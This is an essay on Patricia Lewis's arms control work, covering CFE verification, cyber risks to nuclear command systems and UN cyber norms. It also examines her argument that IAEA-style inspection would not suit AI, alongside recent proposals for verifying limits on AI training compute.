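# Patricia Lewis on arms control for cyber, AI and other emerging technologies

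## Lewis's career in arms control and verification

Patricia Lewis (born 1957) is a British and Irish nuclear physicist and arms control specialist. She directed VERTIC, a London centre that studies how to check whether states keep their treaties, from 1989 to 1997, and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva from 1997 to 2008. She later ran the international security programme at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. After some thirty years of work on tanks, landmines and warheads, she began writing, often with co-authors, about cyberattacks and artificial intelligence (AI) as they relate to nuclear weapons, and about what states might agree on to reduce the danger.

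### Five terms

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, or on how states hold and use them, short of abolishing them, which is disarmament. A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, and it need not be legally binding. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that lowers the risk of misreading another state without limiting its weapons. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement. Nuclear command, control and communications includes the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack and carry decisions to use nuclear weapons, from early-warning radars to radio links with submarines.

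People often confuse the first four. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), or CFE treaty, capped the number of tanks that each Cold War bloc could hold, which is arms control. Foreign inspectors who counted the tanks at a garrison were doing verification. The Vienna Document, which Watson (2020) lists beside the CFE treaty as part of the same European architecture, is a confidence-building measure because states tell one another in advance about large exercises but may keep every tank they own. The usual example of a norm is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. The states that hold them have signed no treaty forbidding their use, yet none has used one in war since 1945.

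### The CFE treaty and what verification requires

Lewis earned a doctorate in nuclear structure physics at Birmingham and lectured at the University of Auckland before joining VERTIC in 1986 as its information officer. During the CFE negotiations she advised the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office on verifying arms reductions, and in 1989–90 she was the British government's expert on a UN study of the UN's role in verification. *Verification of Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (1990), which the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI produced during the talks, includes two chapters by Lewis, one on putting verification methods into practice and the other on verification experiments in the 1960s.

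Twenty-two states signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. Together they undertook to cut more than 38,500 weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Treaty and the Mission*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists each bloc's limits as 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The treaty also limited armoured combat vehicles, and regional ceilings kept either side from massing its whole allowance in one place.

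Checking those numbers required equipment that outsiders could count, declarations of what each state held, access for inspectors, and some response to breaches. This list summarizes the treaty's mechanisms and is not a doctrine of Lewis's.

Tanks are easy to count because they are large, last for decades and are kept at known garrisons. The negotiators still had to agree on how to classify equipment. SIPRI's 1991 report on the treaty includes an appendix on the rules for converting combat-capable trainer aircraft into unarmed trainers and for moving multi-purpose attack helicopters between categories.

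The parties also exchanged information on their forces, which inspectors could check against what they found. If a state declared 120 tanks at a depot and inspectors counted 150, they would know something was wrong even without knowing the national total.

Under the CFE treaty, inspectors visited sites, could demand challenge inspections, and watched the destruction of surplus weapons. Satellites were also used for monitoring, and the treaty prohibited concealment that would impede this, according to NTI, a US foundation concerned with weapons of mass destruction. The 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles had set a precedent, allowing more than 250 on-site inspections in its first year. Verification took considerable labour. The Federation of American Scientists records that every European signatory of the CFE treaty set up a verification agency or a special military staff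 office, with Britain, France and Germany choosing full agencies.

A state that suspected a breach could complain to the Joint Consultative Group, a committee of the parties that also dealt with disputes over interpretation. The committee could discuss a problem but could not compel any party to act, which was the treaty's weakness. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and no inspection procedure could have prevented either step. Simonet (2025) calls the treaty defunct but argues that its definitions and procedures could one day serve a ceasefire in Ukraine.

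### UNIDIR: an early look at information technology

Two years after Lewis took over UNIDIR, the institute and the UN's disarmament department hosted a private meeting in Geneva on information technology and international security. More than 60 people from over 40 countries came. In a resolution, the UN General Assembly welcomed the meeting as a "timely initiative".

The unsigned summary, UNIDIR's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (1999), lists as a key finding that existing approaches to arms control were "unlikely to be effective" in limiting the capabilities states could develop for information operations, or in keeping such capabilities from non-state groups. Some of the reasons appear elsewhere in the document. Victims of an electronic attack struggle to identify the attacker, or even to tell a vandal from a hostile state. A few major powers had built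 up offensive capabilities and wanted to stay free to use them, while states that felt exposed wanted multilateral restraint. Participants also disagreed about whether talks should cover only networks or also the content they carry, a dispute that involves propaganda and censorship as much as security.

Attribution is a severe problem for cyber arms control when compared with the CFE treaty, because nobody can respond to a breach without knowing who committed it. Participants at the meeting leaned towards practical measures instead: more trustworthy systems, better laws on computer crime, and centres where states could exchange warnings and trace intrusions. Many participants, though not all, thought the existing laws of armed conflict could be adequate if states adapted them. Lewis's institute co-hosted the meeting, but the summary does not name her, so none of these views can be treated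 as her own position.

### Norms, vetoes and the landmine treaty

While at UNIDIR, Lewis wrote *Arms Control, Disarmament and the United Nations* (2004) with Ramesh Thakur, then a senior official of the United Nations University. The article appeared in an issue of UNIDIR's journal titled *Strengthening Disarmament and Security*. They argued that the control of weapons since 1945 had rested on norms, treaties and coercion, and that all three were under attack.

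They put great weight on the nuclear taboo, writing that norms, not deterrence, had made the use of nuclear weapons unacceptable. As evidence, they pointed to the many times a nuclear state could have used its weapons without fear of retaliation but did not, even when that meant defeat. This is a fair argument that deterrence is not the whole explanation, but it does not establish that the norm was the cause, because a government may also hold back when the weapon has no useful target or when its allies would desert it.

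Lewis and Thakur acknowledged that a norm does not constrain a state that rejects its legitimacy, and they used India as their example. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, they broke no treaty, since neither had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that allows five states to hold nuclear weapons and commits them to pursue disarmament. The UN Security Council, whose five permanent members are those same states, still condemned the tests, though it had never condemned any of the more than 2,000 earlier ones. India dismissed the resolution. Lewis and Thakur concluded that non-proliferation cannot last without disarmament, because as long as one country has nuclear weapons, others will try to get them. That is too strong as a general law, since most states without the weapons have never seriously tried to get them. The narrower point about hypocrisy is better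 supported, because the Indian government used exactly that argument.

They cared about procedure nearly as much as principle. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the standing forum for negotiating arms control treaties, works by consensus, so any one of its members (66 at the time) could block everything. After it finished the text of the nuclear test ban in 1996, it negotiated nothing else except for a few weeks in August 1998. They wrote that the consensus rule had become "a convenient cover for countries that want to block progress". India had vetoed even the test ban text in Geneva, and Australia got round the rule by taking it to the General Assembly in New York, which approved it by 158 votes to 3.

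Lewis and Thakur preferred the example of the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Nearly 100 like-minded states agreed on its text in Oslo, outside the deadlocked forum in Geneva, with non-governmental organisations taking part. Lewis and Thakur thought the states in Oslo reached consensus because they could vote, whereas the insistence on consensus in Geneva produced stalemate.

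Leaving a blocked forum can produce a treaty text, but it does not bring in the states whose weapons matter most. The United States, China and India, all major producers of mines, stayed out of the Ottawa Convention, and the test ban has still not entered into force because India and other states whose ratification it needs have withheld it. Lewis and Thakur partly concede this when they warn against being "mesmerized by the illusion of a numerical majority" while decisions follow national security and power. This concession makes their argument much weaker for weapons that only a handful of states possess.

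### Iraq and the trouble with enforcement

Judging by how often she returns to it, Lewis learned more about verification from Iraq than from any other case. In the 2004 article, she and Thakur credited the first UN inspection body, UNSCOM, with finding and destroying most of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction between 1991 and 1998, despite constant evasion. They also noted that UNSCOM fell because revelations that American intelligence had abused it destroyed its standing. They wrote that its successor, UNMOVIC, found more in a few months before the 2003 war, with little useful intelligence, than the American-led survey group had found since the invasion.

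That is strong evidence for what inspectors can do once they are inside a country, but it is less useful for working out how to get them in. Few states will ever negotiate under the pressure Iraq faced. It accepted UNSCOM after losing a war, and Lewis and Thakur write that it admitted UNMOVIC only under threat of massive military action.

Some years later, Lewis returned to this lesson in an essay of her own, *Verification, Compliance, and Enforcement*, a response to George Perkovich and James Acton's study *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*. Perkovich and Acton had suggested that tougher enforcement might make up for imperfect verification. Lewis disagreed because verification had historically worked better than the enforcement meant to follow it, except in Iraq in 1991. Inspectors' evidence rarely reaches a court. It goes to the press, to a treaty's political bodies or to the Security Council,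 where governments find it hard to agree even when the evidence is overwhelming, "as every potential violator knows". She offered no remedy. She wrote that automatic penalties would not work in practice and that the handling of Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria had shown no consistency.

Her other complaint was that governments had believed their intelligence agencies over the inspectors in 2003, partly because secrecy lends information glamour. She wanted as many independent streams of evidence as possible (inspections, satellite images, journalism, reports by non-governmental organisations, human sources), and she wanted them kept separate. Otherwise, an analyst might count three reports from the same informant as three confirmations.

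The essay also sets out how inspectors might verify the abolition of nuclear weapons, where the four requirements of the CFE treaty are harder to meet. States would declare what they had. Inspectors would count, seal and tag the items, sample them at random, and keep a chain of custody. But an outsider who watches a warhead being dismantled may learn how to build one. Lewis therefore proposed using remote sensors and sealed containers, and accounting for the material going in and out. To confirm that a sealed object is a warhead, inspectors could test for a set of defining characteristics or compare its radiation spectrum with a reference spectrum, behind an "information barrier" that hides the sensitive data. She judged that the dismantling of warheads could be verified in this way, after a great deal of experiment.

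Past production worried her more, because ordinary measurement error on a large stock is large. One per cent of 100 tonnes of plutonium is a tonne, enough for more than a hundred bombs. She warned that a reader who did not know this could mistake unavoidable uncertainty for missing material, and that a malevolent reader could pretend to make the same mistake. She thought these difficulties made a strong case for a treaty banning the production of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs need) for weapons. She also wanted states to cover past production and existing stocks, either in that treaty or in a separate agreement. For verification in general, she raised the idea of monitoring the most dangerous activities more closely than the rest, taking diminishing returns and false alarms into account, but she said it still needed extensive study.

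Lewis also thought that nuclear specialists had ignored what other fields had learned, and she referred readers to Disarmament as Humanitarian Action, a UNIDIR project begun while she worked there. One of the project's books, *Alternative Approaches in Multilateral Decision Making*, compares arms control with negotiations on migrant workers, climate change and tobacco. Lewis learned from the project the value of "cognitive diversity", meaning people who think about a problem in different ways, and of monitoring by civil society, such as the *Landmine Monitor*.

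### Later posts

Lewis was still at UNIDIR when she served on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission from 2004 to 2006 under Hans Blix, the former head of UNMOVIC, according to the Nuclear Security Working Group's biography of her. She was deputy director of a non-proliferation centre in Monterey, California, from 2008 to 2012 and then moved to Chatham House, where she co-wrote a 2018 paper on cyber threats to nuclear weapons. She also co-directed the Global Commission on Internet Governance from 2014 to 2016.

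Her work at Chatham House also covered subjects other than weapons. She told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, in a session published as *Biosecurity and National Security* (2020), that preparedness "falls prey to the concerns of today", and asked for a legislative framework, with parliamentary scrutiny, to protect it.

*The Scientific Advisory Group* (Lewis and Mian, 2025) lists Lewis as an independent consultant in Cork, Ireland. She and Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton University, co-chair the group, whose 15 experts advise the member states of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021. The members serve in their individual capacities, and the group's reports are collective work.

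## Norms and confidence-building measures for cyber threats to nuclear weapons

Lewis made her main case on cyber threats to nuclear weapons in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), written with Beyza Unal, then a research fellow at Chatham House. They argued that a government that wants to lower the risk of nuclear war must now lower cyber risks too. They claimed only that new technology had made old dangers worse. They had published an earlier version as a chapter of *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks*, which Borrie, Caughley and Wan (2017) edited for UNIDIR.

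### The argument, premise by premise

Engineers designed the first nuclear weapons systems when computers were primitive, and gave little thought to hostile code. Governments have since added digital parts to warning, communication and guidance equipment, often from commercial suppliers. Each part may give an intruder a new way in, through the supplier, during maintenance or with an employee's help. Keeping a system off the internet protects it less than officials once assumed. The Stuxnet attack damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection.

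The evidence for this premise is uneven. Unal and Lewis relied mostly on American information because other nuclear states publish so little, and several of their examples are press reports about conventional weapons. One concerned an old version of Windows aboard a new British aircraft carrier. The Ministry of Defence said the software would be gone before the ship entered service. Andrew Futter was more guarded in RUSI's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2016), judging the challenge considerable but "nuanced", with large differences between states and between systems.

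The second premise is that a state may not know that an intruder has compromised its weapons. Malware can lie dormant for years, and the victim may never find it. The United States reportedly got into parts of North Korea's missile programme and made tests fail. North Korean engineers would have trouble telling sabotage from poor workmanship, and a search that found nothing would not rule out sabotage.

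Unal and Lewis then argue that such doubts make a crisis more dangerous. Warning of an attack is supposed to come from at least two independent sources, such as radar and satellites, before anyone considers a nuclear response. If officials suspect that someone has tampered with one source, they lose that cross-check when they have the least time to replace it. Unal and Lewis do not develop the point that doubt can affect leaders differently. A president who distrusts an alarm may wait, which is safer, but one who fears that the missiles will soon stop working has a reason to launch them now.

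A state that secretly disables some of its rival's missiles creates a different problem. It feels protected while the rival still trusts its arsenal, so both may take risks they would avoid if they knew the facts. In the 2017 chapter, Unal and Lewis applied this worry to American plans to disable missiles before launch, which require getting into the adversary's network well in advance. They thought a cyber version of missile defence might be far more destabilising than the interceptors in eastern Europe that Russia already called a direct threat.

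From these premises they conclude that reducing cyber risks in this setting is a way of reducing nuclear risks. How much that matters depends partly on how likely an attack is. Unal and Lewis called the likelihood of attempts "relatively high" and rising, but acknowledged that the probabilities are hard to quantify. Two months later, Unal wrote in *Cyber Armageddon* (2018) that an attack would need "extraordinary state-level capabilities". Lindsay also stressed in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) how hard it is to gain covert control of nuclear command, control and communications, but still expected attempts to cause confusion among decision-makers.

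These judgements are compatible if attempts are common but rarely succeed. That is enough for the argument, because a leader who only suspects an intrusion already has grounds for doubt. But it suggests that terrorists and criminal gangs, whom Unal and Lewis also discuss, matter much less than rival states.

### What each remedy is meant to prevent

Cyber incident hotlines are meant to stop a government from misreading an intrusion. A government that finds malware in a warning system may take it for the start of a war, and a hotline lets it ask the other side before it acts. A denial proves little, since a guilty government would also deny responsibility. The hotline therefore helps most when the other side can offer something to check, such as help with tracing the intrusion.

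Ordinary hotlines have a mixed record. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, reports that the military line between India and Pakistan, which dates from 1971, helped them reach a ceasefire in May 2025. The line between their prime ministers was officially launched twice and is rarely used. She suggests regular meetings between the officials who would have to answer the calls.

More decision time protects against haste, above all against acting on an unchecked false alarm. Unal and Lewis do not explain how states would gain that time. A state that keeps its missiles in fixed silos may fear losing them to a first strike if it waits.

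They also want more people to share responsibility for the decision, so that one person's error or panic has less effect. In the United States, the president confers with senior officials but has the final authority. However, wider consultation takes time and gives an intruder more people to deceive or recruit. That is a real drawback by their own account, which describes people as both the strongest and the weakest link in security.

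Restraint in tense periods prevents a routine activity from looking like preparation for war. The example given is Russia's decision to cancel air force exercises and planned missile tests after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is weak evidence that states would show such restraint in a crisis with each other, because Russia had no quarrel with the United States that day and gave up little by standing down. Either country would give up far more by taking the same step in a confrontation between the two, when it might think that cancelling an exercise left it exposed.

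Back-up routes, some digital and some analogue, keep orders and warnings moving when a component fails. They also help a commander who has lost contact with headquarters and might otherwise assume that an attack caused the silence. The routes must be independent, because two channels that depend on the same faulty part will both give the same wrong information. Lewis wanted inspectors' sources kept separate after Iraq for the same reason.

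Finally, Unal and Lewis want leaders themselves, not their deputies or staff, to take part in simulations with little time and unreliable information. Otherwise a president or prime minister may not learn how uncertain the data can be until a real emergency.

A government can adopt most of these measures alone, including allowing more time, consulting more people, maintaining an analogue line and holding rehearsals for its leaders. Only the hotline requires another state's agreement. This makes the measures easier to start, but rivals gain little reassurance from changes they cannot see, and restraint works only if the other state notices it.

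Unal and Lewis discuss arms control itself in only one sentence, writing that states, once they understand these pressures, "can explore arms control and other cooperative security measures". They propose no particular limit and no way to verify that a state is showing restraint in cyberspace, a striking omission given how long Lewis had worked on verification.

### Counting the scenarios

Unal and Lewis ask defence planners to work through possible attacks. They count at least 18 scenarios with one aggressor and one defender among the nine states that hold nuclear weapons. They may have counted each state once in each role (9 × 2). But an Indian operation against Pakistan would differ greatly from one against China, so it makes sense to count each pair of aggressor and defender separately. Any of the nine states could attack any of the other eight, which gives 72 pairs (9 × 8).

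The count of 72 attacker-victim pairs leaves out deception. If the attacker makes the intrusion look like the work of a third nuclear-armed state, there are 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 combinations of attacker, victim and wrongly blamed state. Unal and Lewis call their figure of 18 a minimum, but a planner who considered only 18 would miss most of the cases.

Hotlines work in both directions, so linking every pair of the nine nuclear-armed states would take 36 lines. Some are needed more than others. Messmer concentrates on the United States and Russia, the United States and China, the five nuclear states within the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a group, and India and Pakistan. These cover 11 of the 36 pairs. She leaves out North Korea because she sees little prospect of dialogue with it, but two of Unal and Lewis's three example scenarios involve North Korea.

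A shared line could replace the ten separate ones among the five treaty powers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, is building a prototype that would allow two-way and group contact. Messmer notes that the five powers have discussed the idea since 2019 but have not adopted it.

Planners can also choose scenarios by what would go wrong. In June 2017, a study group convened by NTI analysed four scenarios, chosen to represent the cyber threats with the gravest consequences for nuclear weapons. This is a more practical way to begin, because one safeguard, such as an independent check on warning data, may protect against many attackers.

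### Secrecy and public pressure

Unal and Lewis concede several obstacles to their programme. Intelligence agencies have a reason to keep software flaws secret, because a flaw that endangers a country's own systems may also give access to an adversary's. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the adversary can fix the flaw too. Critics accused the US National Security Agency of keeping flaws secret in this way after the WannaCry attack of 2017, which spread malicious software around the world.

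Governments accept that international law applies in cyberspace, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to that law, offers some advice on how states should behave. But states have not agreed where the red lines are. Unal and Lewis expect nuclear-armed governments to keep quiet about their weaknesses, both in public and with one another. Britain and the United States may be an exception because their systems are closely linked.

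In response, they call for public pressure, with academics, think tanks and non-governmental organisations demanding information and reassurance. They also call on governments to hold open discussions with the media and parliamentarians, including governments of countries that have no nuclear weapons of their own but host an ally's or rely on them for protection.

This could work in some places. Their own paper contains a good example, though they do not use it for this purpose. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. It reported weaknesses in how the laboratory identified users, encrypted sensitive information and monitored compliance. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency responded with a programme to manage such risks across the organisation. The auditors had access to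 the laboratory and published their general findings without details that would help intruders.

Public pressure seems much less likely to work in Russia, China or North Korea, where parliaments and the press have little power over the armed forces. Outsiders would also find public reassurances hard to judge, because the supporting evidence would usually be secret. Public pressure may therefore improve security in the more open nuclear states while doing little for trust between rivals.

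### Satellites and a "community of the willing"

In a 2017 chapter, two years before the paper with Unal, Lewis tried another approach, for satellites. Nuclear forces use satellites for warning, communication and navigation, and civilian life depends on them too. The chapter describes the disruption that even an accident can cause. In 2016 a software fault led 15 GPS satellites to broadcast times that were wrong by 13 microseconds, and telecommunications companies suffered thousands of errors over 12 hours.

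Livingstone and Lewis (2016), in *Space, the Final Frontier for Cybersecurity?*, proposed a voluntary "community of the willing" of capable states, companies in the satellite supply chain and insurers. Its members would share threat information and write industry-led standards under light regulation. They chose this form because they thought the UN and the International Telecommunication Union worked too slowly to keep up with attackers, and they described international diplomacy as "moving at glacial pace".

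They also recommended an "actor-neutral" approach, in which defenders focus more on what an attacker could do than on who the attacker is. This avoids the problem of attribution when the aim is protection, but it doesn't help a government decide whether, and against whom, to respond.

A voluntary group does not bind the states most likely to attack. The landmine treaty that Lewis praised in 2004 had a similar weakness, since major producers stayed out. But the comparison is only partly fair, because a satellite operator that adopts better security is safer even if every attacker ignores the standards, while a mine ban restricts only those who join.

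Livingstone and Lewis also acknowledged that organisations have seldom shared cybersecurity information successfully, and called this perhaps the most critical failure of all. Success would be hard to measure, because it would mean fewer attacks, and victims rarely report attacks. They recommended penalties for companies that fall short and regulatory controls for critical systems, so they did not expect goodwill to be enough.

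### Limits on targets

The preface to *One Internet* (2016), the report of the Global Commission on Internet Governance, lists Lewis as co-director, with Fen Osler Hampson, both among the commission's members and in the secretariat that supported the drafting. Former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt chaired the commission. It had no official standing; according to the digital rights group EFF, two think tanks set it up with 29 invited experts. The members supported the report as a whole but did not all agree with every detail, so no single recommendation can be taken as Lewis's personal view.

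The commission told governments to stop trying to write treaties that limit cyber weapons. It held that nobody could verify such treaties and that offensive and defensive code cannot be separated. A program that probes a network for weaknesses, for example, may serve the network's owner or its enemy. The commission instead wanted governments to negotiate limits on targets. It urged UN members not to use cyber weapons against the core infrastructure of the internet, and asked governments and others to pledge not to attack the parts of a country's critical infrastructure that civilians mainly use.

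That leaves a gap in the area that worried Unal and Lewis. The commission listed nuclear weapons among the systems facing more damaging attacks, but a pledge about mainly civilian infrastructure does not protect a military warning radar. It is also unclear how the pledge would treat a satellite that serves both airlines and missile crews.

Limits on targets don't require inspectors to count code, which would be hopeless, but someone still has to detect a breach and identify who committed it. The commission saw no technical solution to attribution, though it thought intelligence could sometimes support a plausible case, as when the United States blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony. It judged the existing taboo on cyberattacks weak but hoped it might grow. The nuclear taboo that Lewis and Thakur described has the advantage that the whole world would know if a state broke it.

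### UN norms in 2026

The commission built on a 2015 report by a UN group of governmental experts, which set out 11 norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. In Livingstone and Lewis's summary of that report, states should not use proxies for wrongful acts online, should respond when another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack asks for help, and should protect the integrity of the supply chain.

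The 11 norms are still voluntary in 2026, and none deals specifically with nuclear command, control and communications. A UN working group open to all member states reaffirmed them when it finished its work in July 2025, and agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to continue the talks from 2026. States have also set up a directory of official contacts for cyber incidents, which is closer to the hotlines that Unal and Lewis wanted. They remain divided over whether a binding treaty should follow.

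Messmer, who works in the Chatham House programme that Lewis once ran, wrote after the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. She uses "arms control" to cover confidence-building measures and norms of behaviour as well as agreed limits on weapons. She expects states to be unwilling or unable to share their software code, which makes verification much harder, so she suggests agreements on behaviour instead. She advises starting with newer technologies and domains where governments have not yet hardened their positions, such as space and the role of AI in nuclear decisions.

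Livingstone and Lewis looked for willing participants, while Messmer looks for subjects that even rivals might still discuss. Her approach is the better starting point for nuclear risk, since the states that most need to talk are adversaries, but it suits space and AI better than cyber. At the meeting UNIDIR co-hosted in 1999, major powers were already guarding their freedom to use offensive tools while more exposed states sought restraint, and those positions have probably hardened in the 27 years since. Messmer sees value in technical talks between the United States and Russia on cyber and space, but she admits that Russia has shown little interest in discussing emerging technologies among the five treaty powers.

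Lewis has little evidence of what governments might accept. She contacted more than 30 arms control experts in Europe and North America and received ten replies, which are little help in judging what China or India would agree to.

One of Messmer's more modest proposals is for all five powers to exchange notices of ballistic missile launches, as Russia already does with both the United States and China. Other states can detect a launch and compare it with the notice, but they have no comparable way to check a promise to stay out of a rival's command network.

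## Why Lewis says nuclear-style inspection would not work for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, both backed the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Lewis and Yasmin Afina, a researcher at UNIDIR, disagreed in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), a short comment that Chatham House published that June.

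Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, and a deep fear of nuclear war led governments to found the IAEA in 1957. Part of Afina and Lewis's case against nuclear-style inspection for AI was that they saw "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk". They also thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from documented harms, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries, and that moving too fast to control AI could do harm.

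Nuclear inspectors can look for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, because nobody can build a bomb without one of them and both leave detectable traces. AI is mostly software, has uses everywhere, and spreads easily, especially when developers publish their models. Afina and Lewis concluded that IAEA-type methods would not work for AI.

These two claims are independent. AI could be extremely dangerous and still give inspectors nothing to count.

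### How safeguards detect a diversion

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. A state declares its material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that hold it. Inspectors compare each plant's books with the state's reports, count and measure items, and send samples to a laboratory. They also use seals and cameras to monitor material that should not move between visits.

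At the end of each accounting period, inspectors work out a balance. Suppose a plant began the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 300 kg and shipped 290 kg. It should hold 510 kg. If inspectors measure 502 kg, the missing 8 kg is "material unaccounted for". A one per cent measurement error would explain about 5 kg of that. Lewis had raised this problem of measurement error about much larger stocks.

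Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb: seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to visit often enough to notice a loss before the missing material could be turned into those parts. They look for both the sudden removal of a significant quantity and gradual removals that add up to one.

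The 8 kg figure partly reflects the cost of inspections. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, and that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. Some critics want a larger cut. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to reduce the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold.

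Inspectors cannot find undeclared nuclear material just by checking a state's accounts. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's record extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. After inspectors found undeclared material and activities in some states, the agency drew up an additional protocol in 1997 to help it check that declarations are complete as well as correct.

### What would the equivalent be for AI?

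Inspectors would need to count something that a dangerous AI system requires. A trained model is a poor candidate because it is a file of numbers that a thief can copy without removing the original, so comparing receipts with shipments would not reveal the theft.

Chips are a more promising target for inspection. Afina and Lewis grant that training an AI system can require "supercomputers with tremendous processing power", but they treat this as a minor qualification because people then use the systems so widely. Proposals for verifying AI agreements start from this hardware requirement.

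It would be hard to set a "significant quantity" for computing power. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, calls it a moving target, because better algorithms get the same result from less computation. Experts also disagree about the initial threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them cap the computation a developer may use to train a model, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, whereas the disputed figures for plutonium differ by a factor of eight.

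A cap does make it possible to calculate something like the IAEA's conversion times. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if it runs at roughly 40 per cent of its peak. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 would reach the lowest cap in 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table combines this arithmetic with Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of how each size of cluster looks from outside.

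| H100s in the cluster | What an observer would see | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |

Satellites can help enforce a high cap, since anyone who wanted to break it within a year or so would need a very large site. But someone could break the lowest cap in a month using a cluster that looks like a hospital from above.

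### Verifying chips and computing power

Koopmanschap and Barten offer the most useful recent account because they ask where verification would fail. They divide verification into tracking new chips, monitoring activity at known data centres, and finding hidden ones.

Tracking new chips looks feasible for now because few companies can produce them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, only three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential chipmaking machines. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest article in AI Frontiers, counters that smugglers have already moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, and that Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. Both points are serious, but smuggling under American export controls is weak evidence of how much would occur under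 an agreement that China had joined.

In known data centres, inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that auditors could also ask owners at short notice to send back particular chips, which resembles the random sampling that Lewis proposed for warheads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that a cheat might disguise forbidden training as permitted work.

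Hidden data centres are the weak point of AI inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, about the power draw of a 10,000-chip cluster, but missed all four smaller ones. Even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner tried to conceal it.

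They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip limit comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say they do not consider consumer graphics chips, how the United States and China would check each other, or what would happen after someone found a violation. The last omission is a large one because Lewis had concluded from Iraq that enforcement usually fails before verification does.

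Inspection also has to protect secrets. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training methods, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry. The "information barrier" that Lewis described for warheads addresses a similar problem. Engineers are now looking for an AI version. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's incoming and outgoing traffic without relying on a processor that both sides must trust.

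Afina and Lewis could have made a stronger political objection, which is that an IAEA for AI would have to be strictest with the governments that have accepted the least nuclear inspection. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons. In the five nuclear-weapon states within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it works under voluntary offers and draws conclusions only about "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Two of those five, the United States and China, hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

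Afina and Lewis are right about containment for models that anyone can download and for most everyday uses of AI. They go too far in ruling out IAEA-type methods altogether, because very large training runs depend on physical equipment that inspectors could count if the main powers let them in.

### The evidence since 2023

Afina and Lewis said only that hard evidence was missing "at the moment". They wanted existential risks considered step by step as evidence came in, and a good deal of evidence has come in since.

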